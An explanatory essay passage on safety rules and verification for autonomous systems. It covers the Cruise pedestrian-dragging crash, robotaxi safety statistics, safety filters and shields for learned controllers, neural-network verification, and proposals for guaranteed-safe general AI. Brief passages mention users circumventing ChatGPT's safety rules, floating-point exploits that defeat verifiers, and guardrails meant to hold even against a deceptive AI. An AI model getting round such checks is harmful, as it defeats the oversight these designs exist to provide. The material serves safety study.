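Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used its own software rather than Mobileye's, but its cars also followed explicit safety rules, including one for what to do after a collision. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to analyze its worst accident, and sent the technical analysis to its regulators in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses that analysis and an accompanying law firm's report to reconstruct the accident second by second.

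On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman crossing against her signal walked through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.

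The car's sensors had been tracking her for more than half a minute. Its software checked whether she or the Nissan would enter the car's path, but not whether they would hit each other, and it lost track of her soon after the Nissan hit her. Exponent concluded that the second collision may have been unavoidable and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. But it also calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car began braking about half a second after she landed.

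The rule for collisions then made things worse. Cruise's software chose the car's response to each collision based on its likely severity. For a frontal collision with a person, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. For a side impact, which the software treated as less severe, it would pull over into the outermost lane, away from traffic. The software used tracking data from the moment before the impact to work out where it had occurred. Only the woman's raised leg was then in view of the relevant laser sensors, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car.

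The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the rule for side impacts should have kept it there, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then set off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because another part of the software detected a mismatch in wheel speeds. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, when it was already moving.

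Exponent found no evidence of a hardware or software fault. As with the interlock at Warsaw, the rule worked as its designers intended with the information it received. The failure was mainly one of perception, because the software was wrong about where she was. Recognising the object as a person would not have helped, since the software already treated everything the car hit, except vehicles, as a possible person.

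The specification also had a gap. The car was trying to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily one that minimizes it. Pulling over protects a damaged car from the traffic behind it, but it is the wrong thing to do if someone might be underneath. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman's later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), suggests that the car should have waited for remote staff to confirm that it could move. That rule would have worked even though the software had misjudged the pedestrian's position.

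Following RSS would probably not have prevented the dragging. Its five rules are about avoiding crashes, and none covers what a car should do with a person trapped beneath it. Under RSS, the Nissan would probably be at fault for the first impact, though the fifth rule might have required the Cruise car to act during the half-second it lost before braking.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not told regulators in its first meetings with them that the car had dragged the woman. That November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because it could make them pull over after a collision when they should stay still, according to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. Cruise said that its own analysis agreed with Exponent's findings and that it had updated the software.

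### When cars wait for help

Requiring a car to wait for a person's approval can also cause trouble. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and driverless taxis from Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before they proceed. So many cars asked at once that some waited a long time for an answer. This was a model gap, because the precaution worked at a single broken light but assumed that few cars would need help at the same time.

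Outsiders often cannot tell whether a stationary car has followed a cautious rule or failed. Yoshida, in *AV Industry's Safety-First Motto Invites Pushback, Backfire*, lists several incidents from April 2026, including a driverless car that got stuck and blocked traffic in Nashville. She complains that companies answer questions about such incidents with a safety slogan and little explanation. More caution would have helped another robotaxi, which a flood swept away in San Antonio that month.

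### How often driverless cars crash

One accident can expose a flaw in a safety rule without showing that the cars are dangerous on average. Cruise said the woman was the first pedestrian injured in an accident involving one of its cars in over five million miles. That is too few miles to establish much about average safety, but Waymo has since published figures covering far more.

Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026, and that the company's advantage over human drivers was largest for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that it had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. Those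 figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,025. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives a reduction of 95 per cent for serious crashes.

Waymo has a stake in these results, but other evidence supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. The reduction was 90 per cent when the comparison was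 limited to recent cars with modern driver assistance.

The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes an earlier study of 7.1 million miles in which Waymo had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes but only 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police, so the result depends on which crashes are counted. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on crashes with human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the IIHS's overall result.

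Deaths are harder to compare than injuries. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so human drivers would have about three in Waymo's 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Mobileye's researchers were right that mileage could not soon demonstrate the death rate they wanted, since that would take 30 billion miles, over a hundred times Waymo's total. But the statistical approach, which they called "naive at best", has now provided strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. This evidence is not a test of RSS, because Waymo's cars do not run Mobileye's software.

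Crash rates also leave out some of the behaviour that safety rules are meant to prevent. Yoshida criticises robotaxi companies whose cars have driven past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. Passing a bus this way doesn't change a car's crash rate unless the car hits a child.

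## 2017–2026: Proofs and safety filters for learned controllers

Mobileye's rules are short enough for engineers to check by hand. But many robots and vehicles now choose some of their actions with a *neural network*, a mathematical function whose thousands or millions of numerical settings come from training. In *reinforcement learning*, one way to train such a network, a program tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. Nobody writes a specification for each step of the resulting controller, so the methods that worked for driverless trains and operating-system kernels are hard to apply. Some engineers put a small, checkable filter between the network and the machine. Others try to prove facts about the network itself.

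### A simple controller in reserve

The idea of a safety filter predates the recent boom in machine learning. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, calls it "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a fast one that is unverified. The combined system runs the fast program, which is only allowed to rearrange the items, and then checks that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

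Moving machines are harder to protect because there is often no way to test whether a command is correct. Sha's *Simplex architecture* instead tests whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. A decision module switches between an unverified "advanced" controller, which normally drives the machine, and a simple "baseline" controller, which serves as a backup.

*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) gives an exact condition for switching from the advanced controller to the baseline controller. A state is *recoverable* if the baseline controller could take over from it and keep the machine safe forever. At fixed intervals, the switching module computes every state that the advanced controller's current command could lead to before the next check. It allows the command only if all these states are safe and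 the machine is sure to be in a recoverable state at the next check. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over. The proof is by induction. If the machine is in a recoverable state at one check, then by the next check either it is in a recoverable state again or the baseline controller has already taken over.

Suppose a robot is heading for a wall at 4 metres per second, can brake at 2 m/s², and has a decision module that checks it every half second. It needs 4 metres to stop. If the advanced controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the robot will cover 2.25 metres before the next check and reach 5 m/s, from which it needs another 6.25 metres to stop. The module must refuse the command unless the wall is more than 8.5 metres away. At 8 metres the robot could still stop if it braked immediately, but not if it accelerated for half a second first. Mobileye's formula gives the same 8.5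 metres for a stationary car ahead, if the response time is half a second.

The proof assumes reliable hardware. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) write in *RSimplex* that Simplex may not work correctly after a physical failure that changes how the machine responds. If wear reduces the robot's braking to 1 m/s², it needs 12.5 metres to stop from 5 m/s, and the trusted controller will drive it into the wall.

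Simplex can also greatly reduce performance. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, point out that in the traditional design the baseline controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. Their version can return control to a neural network after retraining it.

### Shields

A *shield* is a governor, computed from a formal model, that permits only actions after which the system can still stay safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield by treating control as a game between the system and its surroundings. The surroundings move, the system responds, and the system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. An algorithm finds the *winning region*, the set of states from which the system can avoid losing whatever the surroundings do. The shield then blocks every action that might lead out of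 this region.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that fills at up to 2 litres per second. Once a controller opens the inflow valve, it must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the controller from opening the valve above 93 litres, because the tank could gain 6 litres before the valve can close again. They proved that their shields enforce the specification and block an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

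For example, suppose a robot is in a one-lane aisle of six cells, numbered from the left, with a parking bay next to cell 1. A forklift is further to the right. On each turn the robot moves one cell or stays put, and then the forklift moves up to two cells along the aisle. They crash if they meet in a cell or one drives through the other. In the model, the forklift never enters the bay.

To find the winning region, the algorithm works backwards from the crashes, much as the one in Electric Elves worked backwards from forbidden meeting times. It deletes the positions from which the forklift can force a crash on its next move, then those from which it can force the robot into a deleted position, and so on until there is nothing left to delete. These positions remain when it is the robot's turn:

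| Forklift's cell | Where the robot is safe |
|---|---|
| 6 | Bay, 1, 2 or 3 |
| 5 | Bay, 1 or 2 |
| 4 | Bay, 1 or 2 |
| 3 | Bay or 1 |
| 2 | Bay or 1 |
| 1 | Bay |

Suppose the forklift is in cell 6, the robot is in cell 2, and the learned controller proposes moving the robot to cell 3. The shield blocks the move, even though cell 3 is empty and the forklift can get only as far as cell 4 this turn. If the forklift did move to cell 4, the robot would be in cell 3, and that pair of positions is not in the table. If the robot then retreated to cell 2, the forklift would catch it there. The shield allows the robot to stay in cell 2, from where it can still reach the bay in time.

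If the forklift can also turn into the bay, a movement the model left out, the shield can force the robot into a collision. When the robot is in cell 1 and the forklift is in cell 2, the only action the shield permits is entering the bay. The forklift then drives through cell 1, turns into the bay and hits the robot.

This is a gap in the model, and the theorem still holds. Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as a win for the system when the environment does something the model excludes, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. Adding the missing movement to the model would not fix this design, because the forklift could then corner the robot from any starting position. The winning region would be empty, so there would be no shield to compute. Designers often have to exclude some behaviour from the model before they can prove anything, as Mobileye did with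 other drivers.

Shields can also affect what a controller learns. If the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the learner still receives the normal reward, training does not discourage it from proposing unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this, but the shield then has to stay on after training. They also recommend keeping it on when the learner is penalized for each unsafe proposal, because penalties do not guarantee that the proposals will stop.

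### Control barrier functions

The grid has a finite number of positions, but a real robot's position and speed vary continuously. For such systems, engineers often use a *control barrier function*, in a form that Aaron Ames and colleagues developed in the 2010s. The designer chooses a function *h* that measures the safety margin, so that *h* is zero or more in safe states and negative outside them. If the state *x* changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, the filter accepts a command *u* only if:

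∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here f(x) is the rate at which the state would change without any command, and g(x) describes the effect of the command. The left side is the rate at which the margin is changing, because ∇h(x) measures how sensitive the margin is to each part of the state. The constant α is positive, so the margin can shrink, but no faster than α times its current size. At zero, it cannot shrink. If the margin starts at h₀ ≥ 0, it will be at least h₀e^(−αt) after time *t*, so it never becomes negative.

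Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall and the command is its speed towards the wall. The margin is the distance minus 1 metre. With α set to 0.5 per second, the condition limits the speed to 2 m/s at 5 metres from the wall, 0.5 m/s at 2 metres and zero at 1 metre. If the learned controller commands a higher speed, the filter substitutes the nearest speed that satisfies the condition. This usually produces smoother motion than Simplex, which switches abruptly from one controller to another.

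The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, show why this matters with a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent a crash. The safe set must therefore exclude such states, and it can be difficult to calculate. One alternative is to choose a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and check whether it would still work. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) proposes a closed-form solution for barrier functions built around such a backup. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no real-time deadline for bringing the system back on course.

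### Limits on average harm

Researchers also use the term "safe reinforcement learning" for training methods that only make harm less likely. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish methods that change what the learner optimises from those that add a filter. A typical method of the first kind assigns a cost to each collision and looks for the controller that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit.

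If the limit is one collision per 1,000 deliveries, a controller that causes ten collisions in 10,000 deliveries meets it exactly. A shield whose model is correct would allow none. A controller could also meet the limit on average while being dangerous in one warehouse out of ten. Methods that limit the average are useful when nobody can write a good enough model to compute a shield from, but they do not make a system safe by construction.

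### ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to warn airline pilots when another aircraft is on a collision course and tell them how fast to climb or descend. Its advice comes from a large table. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* describes how engineers computed this table from a Markov decision process, the kind of model that Electric Elves used for meetings. The model penalises near collisions heavily and alerts lightly, so that the system avoids collisions without giving too many alerts. Minimising the expected penalty doesn't prove that any particular piece of advice is safe.

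Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, modeled aircraft encounters as a *hybrid system*, which combines continuous motion with discrete events such as a new advisory to the pilot. For each advisory, they derived the relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a near mid-air collision, and they proved these safe regions correct with a theorem prover. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the main result, that the aircraft will not collide if the encounter starts in a safe region and every new advisory passes the same test.

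The researchers compared the regions with the table's advice. They proved parts of the table safe, but they also found counterexamples, in which a pilot who followed the advice could still have a near collision. Not all of these would end badly in practice, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice as an encounter develops, so the team also worked out when later advice could still prevent a collision. ACAS X was still in development, so its designers could use the counterexamples to improve it.

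The proof depends on assumptions about both aircraft. Suppose a pilot in level flight is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute because another aircraft at the same height will arrive in 12 seconds. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

| What happens | Vertical gap after 12 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot responds after 5 seconds, pulling up at a quarter of g | 136 feet |
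| The pilot responds after 8 seconds | 61 feet |
| The pilot responds after 5 seconds, but the other aircraft climbs at 500 feet per minute | 36 feet |

Only the pilot in the top row avoids a near collision. The original proof allowed for a delay in the pilot's response but assumed that the other aircraft kept a constant speed and direction. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) criticises this assumption as rigid. It models the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can also manoeuvre and proves conditions under which the pilot can still avoid that aircraft.

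### Checking 45 neural networks

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, gives advice about turning. Its lookup table of advice took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in under 3 megabytes. This made the advice much harder to check, because nobody could go through it entry by entry.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented a way to prove properties of such networks. Each network had 300 internal units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network's calculation is linear once the case for each unit is known. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems that is unrelated to Sha's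 architecture. It chooses between a unit's two cases only when necessary, and can often avoid the choice altogether.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, four of them on most of the 45 networks and the other six on one network each. One property was that the network always gives a good score to "clear of conflict", the advice that no turn is needed, when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved six of the ten properties for every network they were tested on. It ran out of time on some of the other checks and found inputs that violated two of the properties. One violation showed that a network's output differed from the original table, a problem also found in simulations.

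Katz and colleagues had verified networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle, but none of the ten properties guaranteed that the aircraft would never collide. Each property concerned a single piece of advice, while a collision depends on a series of successive pieces of advice. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues list this cumulative effect among the main obstacles to verifying such systems.

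### Rounding errors

Mathematicians can define a neural network with exact numbers, but computers usually run it with *floating-point* numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 from that result gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. The order of operations can vary between computers, and even between software libraries on the same computer.

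Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that floating-point error can invalidate a proof. They studied a verifier meant to prove the *robustness* of image classifiers, which means that no change to the pixels within a small limit will change the classifier's answer. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier could only just certify it as robust, then searched within the limit and found altered versions that the network classified differently. They also constructed networks that made another type of verifier give wrong results.

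The certificates were false for the running program because the verifier's model of the network did not match the program's arithmetic. This is an implementation gap. The errors are tiny and matter only very close to the limit, so they are unlikely to cause an accident by chance, but an attacker can search for them. Jia and Rinard concluded that verifiers must model rounding accurately or allow a margin for it.

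Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic for speed, although it monitored the accumulated error. Yang and colleagues took a stronger precaution in their Simplex design. The numerical tool that finds their safety boundaries can return incorrect solutions, so they check each one with a separate logic solver.

### Seeing what to avoid

Verifiers can now handle much larger networks than they could in 2017. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, and by 2025 the test problems in the field's annual competition included image classifiers with millions. However, most proofs about networks that large cover only small changes to a single image.

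Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that methods for guaranteeing robustness had not scaled to the object detector of a driverless car. They also thought robustness was the wrong goal, because people want a detector to be accurate. A network that misclassifies a certain pedestrian as a lamp-post, and still does so when the image is slightly altered, is robust but inaccurate.

Many shields, such as governors for driverless cars, need a neural network to locate the objects around them. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast these with the guard for a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. That guard can use ordinary navigation equipment, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

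The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 is an example of unreliable perception. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she wheeled a bicycle across the road. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and switched between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle, an unknown object and a bicycle again. As a result, it never correctly predicted her path. A shield that relied on the same information would have had no reliable prediction to check the car's actions against.

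Some researchers respond by learning the shield's model from data, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and weakening the guarantee to a probability. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies what such shields can guarantee. Learning could reveal movements that a designer forgot, but only if they happen often enough to appear in the data. Even if the forklift stayed out of the bay on 300 independent trips, its chance of entering on each trip could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

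### Filters in service

The best-documented safety filters in everyday use protect aircraft, and none of those described here is used with a neural network. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example of his principle. Its normal flight-control software is complex, but its secondary controller uses simpler control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is closer to a shield. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who fainted during a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

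Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. These figures come from the developers, and even their 98 per cent estimate falls short of a guarantee. The individual rescues are still strong evidence, because investigators can examine the flight recordings.

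Auto GCAS also does not prevent mid-air collisions, which AFRL says account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. Engineers successfully flight-tested a combined system for preventing ground and mid-air collisions, but its introduction stalled because the aircraft lacked a suitable data link for sharing their positions.

An F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed in Michigan in December 2020, killing its disoriented pilot. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) calculated that at one point, in a 45-degree dive at 7,500 feet, an immediate hard pull would have recovered the aircraft within about 2,000 feet. The jet's older ground-warning system relied on a radar altimeter that could not get a reading at such steep angles, so it could not warn the pilot in that kind of dive. Auto GCAS might have saved him, but it relies on GPS, and this aircraft's GPS had not been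 tracking any satellites.

Auto GCAS protects human pilots, so its success is only indirect evidence about filters for learned controllers. In principle, a filter's proof does not depend on where the commands come from. But pilots seldom come close to hitting the ground, while a controller trained to maximise speed or efficiency may constantly operate near the filter's limits, where any error in the filter's model would matter much more often.

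Automatic overrides can also cause accidents. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from failing to verify that its software met its safety requirements, and that the failures were all in the requirements themselves. The designers of MCAS had not dealt with the danger of a single sensor going wrong.

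## 2022–2026: Proposals for guaranteed safety in general-purpose AI

A collision-avoidance system has one job, so its engineers can say fairly exactly what it must prevent. A general-purpose AI system may do tasks as different as debugging a payroll program and designing a protein, so nobody can list all the harms it might cause. From 2022, several well-known researchers proposed designs that would make even such systems safe by construction, or nearly so. Some proposals relied on the system's own objectives for safety, and others on the hardware it runs on, a separate checker, or the absence of any goals.

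### Guardrail objectives

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published his design in 2022. One module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts the results of a sequence of actions. A cost module scores the predictions, and the system carries out the sequence with the lowest cost. In slides from July 2023, LeCun (2023) divided the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and guardrail objectives, which he defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The system chooses actions only by minimizing this cost, so a user who sets the task cannot switch the guardrails off.

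Suppose a household robot is fetching hot coffee. The short route passes close to a child and has a task cost of 20, while the long route costs 30. If the guardrail adds a penalty of 8 for carrying a hot cup past a child, the robot still takes the short route, because its total is only 28. With a penalty of 15, the robot would take the long route. An infinite penalty, like the one Electric Elves put on a fourth postponement, would rule out the short route altogether. But if the world model wrongly predicts that the child will have left by then, the guardrail adds nothing to the short route's cost, however large the penalty is.

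The design is also less "immutable" than it seems. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, only the "intrinsic cost" is hard-wired. It deals with immediate trouble, such as damage to the machine or a broken rule of behaviour. A second part, the critic, learns from experience to predict future intrinsic costs. Protection against harms that take time to develop therefore depends on a learned component that can be wrong.

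The hard-wired part has a different problem. Engineers can limit the force of a robot's arm before training because a sensor measures force. They cannot do the same for "frightening a child", because the system has no representation of fear until it learns one, and that representation may change as it keeps learning.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that works on world models. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated guardrail objectives preventing harm in a general-purpose system.

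### Hardware that demands a proof

In *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed not trusting the AI at all. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts from *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula developed in a 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful chips to run only programs that pass this check. They also want "provable contracts", secure hardware that makes a similar check before a drone takes off or a laboratory machine makes DNA. In their main example, terrorists use AI to design and release a virus. The plan would block them at each stage, because the design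 software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would all need proofs of safety that the terrorists could not supply.

No AI, however intelligent, can get a false proof past a sound checker, so it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote the proof was trying to deceive anyone. But the proposed guarantee depends on several things that did not exist in 2023. Tegmark and Omohundro thought the inner workings of neural networks were too messy to verify, so AI tools would have to extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. The hardware would have to resist tampering. Every maker of powerful chips would also have to adopt the same standard, because an attacker could use chips from any maker that had not.

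The specifications would also have to be right. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of writing them, with help from AI, and considered generating the code and the proofs "the two really hard steps". One of their examples suggests that writing the specification can be hard too. They thought it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a system could meet that specification and still let in a thief with a stolen password.

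### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), Tegmark, Omohundro and 15 other researchers brought several such plans under one definition. They argued that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safety rules within a day of its release. The researchers hoped for progress like that made in bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better understanding of the theory eventually cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

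A Guaranteed Safe AI system needs three components besides the AI. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The *specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not. The AI can remain a black box, because its outputs reach the world only if the verifier approves them.

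The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues graded possible ways of building each component. For world models, they placed a trained simulator that nobody can inspect at level 1 and a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited at level 3. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees.

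### An order for DNA

One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is screening orders for synthetic DNA, where a verifier must decide whether a machine may make a sequence that an AI system has designed for a laboratory. They describe a broad version of this task and mention a narrow one among the "low-hanging fruit".

| Component | Broad task: refuse sequences that someone could use to harm health | Narrow task: refuse certain known pathogens |
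|---|---|---|
| World model | How molecules cause disease, and what people might do with them | Almost none |
| Specification | The highest acceptable risk | A list of pathogens and a rule for what counts as a match |
| Verifier | An upper limit on the risk of each sequence | A proof, done once, that the software applies the rule |

For the broad task, suppose the specification allows a risk of at most one in a million, and biologists have three rival models of how such molecules cause disease. The models' risk estimates for the ordered sequence are 0.2, 0.4 and 30 in a million. If the biologists can say how likely each model is to be right, for example 50, 49 and 1 per cent, the verifier can take the weighted average, about 0.6 in a million, and approve the order. If they have no basis for such weights, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty, the verifier can apply the limit to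 each model and reject the order because the third estimate exceeds it. Neither calculation helps if the sequence causes disease in a way that all three models leave out.

The broad task also needs a model of people, because someone might use a harmless-looking sequence as one ingredient of something dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both highly accurate and understandable. They suggested specifying a set of things people might do and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. If the set is small, it may omit what a terrorist would do. If it includes every conceivable use, the verifier may have to refuse most useful orders, just as no shield could protect the warehouse robot once the forklift could go anywhere.

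The narrow task is much more like the verified software that has worked well, such as the seL4 kernel. Biologists could write the list of pathogens, and programmers could prove that the software follows it without a theory of disease. But a new pathogen would pass, because it would not be on the list.

Dalrymple and colleagues also gave a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each DNA order counts as one step, the guarantee for 1,000 orders is 99.9 per cent when ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent when ε is one in a thousand. The proof is the same in both cases and provides no estimate of ε, which has to come from comparing the model with real diseases.

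### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the Université de Montréal, also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) wrote that it appears impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that has no goals, rather than an AI whose goals are constrained.

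"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" (2025) argued that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. The Scientist AI it proposed would be highly intelligent, but it would only report probabilities and would not prefer one outcome to another. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including lies. A Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote X" as an observation to explain, and whether X is true as a separate question.

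Bengio and colleagues called this design "trustworthy and safe by design". They reasoned that the training objective has a single best solution, the correct probability given the data and the system's initial assumptions. A system that had reached this solution could not choose an answer for its effect on people. They expected more computing power to bring the system closer to the solution, making it safer as well as more accurate, but acknowledged that real training only approximates it. Some questions also have no unique answer. A probability that depends on an impossible premise is zero divided by zero, so any answer would satisfy the training objective, and the system should refuse such questions.

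People could still turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. For this reason, and to supervise other AI systems, Bengio and colleagues proposed using it as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability of harm from each proposed action and block the action if that probability exceeded a threshold.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the central claim. Its guardrail compares the odds of harm when the system answers and when it stays silent. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 with silence and 1 in 1,000 with an answer, answering raises the odds about tenfold, or by 2.3 on the paper's logarithmic scale. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold the answer.

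The theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that training produces a predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. It relies on two main ideas. First, a predictor could cause the kinds of harm the theorem covers only by understating the danger in many answers that fit together, and very few possible predictors do that. Second, training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so training does not favour those few.

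Suppose a harmful plan needs 20 separate false reassurances, and a predictor without goals gives each one by accident with probability 1 in 10. If the errors are independent, the chance of all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰. But if the training data contain nothing about a certain poison, the predictor may get all 20 answers wrong for the same reason.

The theorem does not count this second case as a failure, because Bengio and colleagues measure danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data, not by what is true. They exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. The conclusion also depends on their assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are. One essential part, the software that would sort raw text into facts and claims, exists only as a list of requirements.

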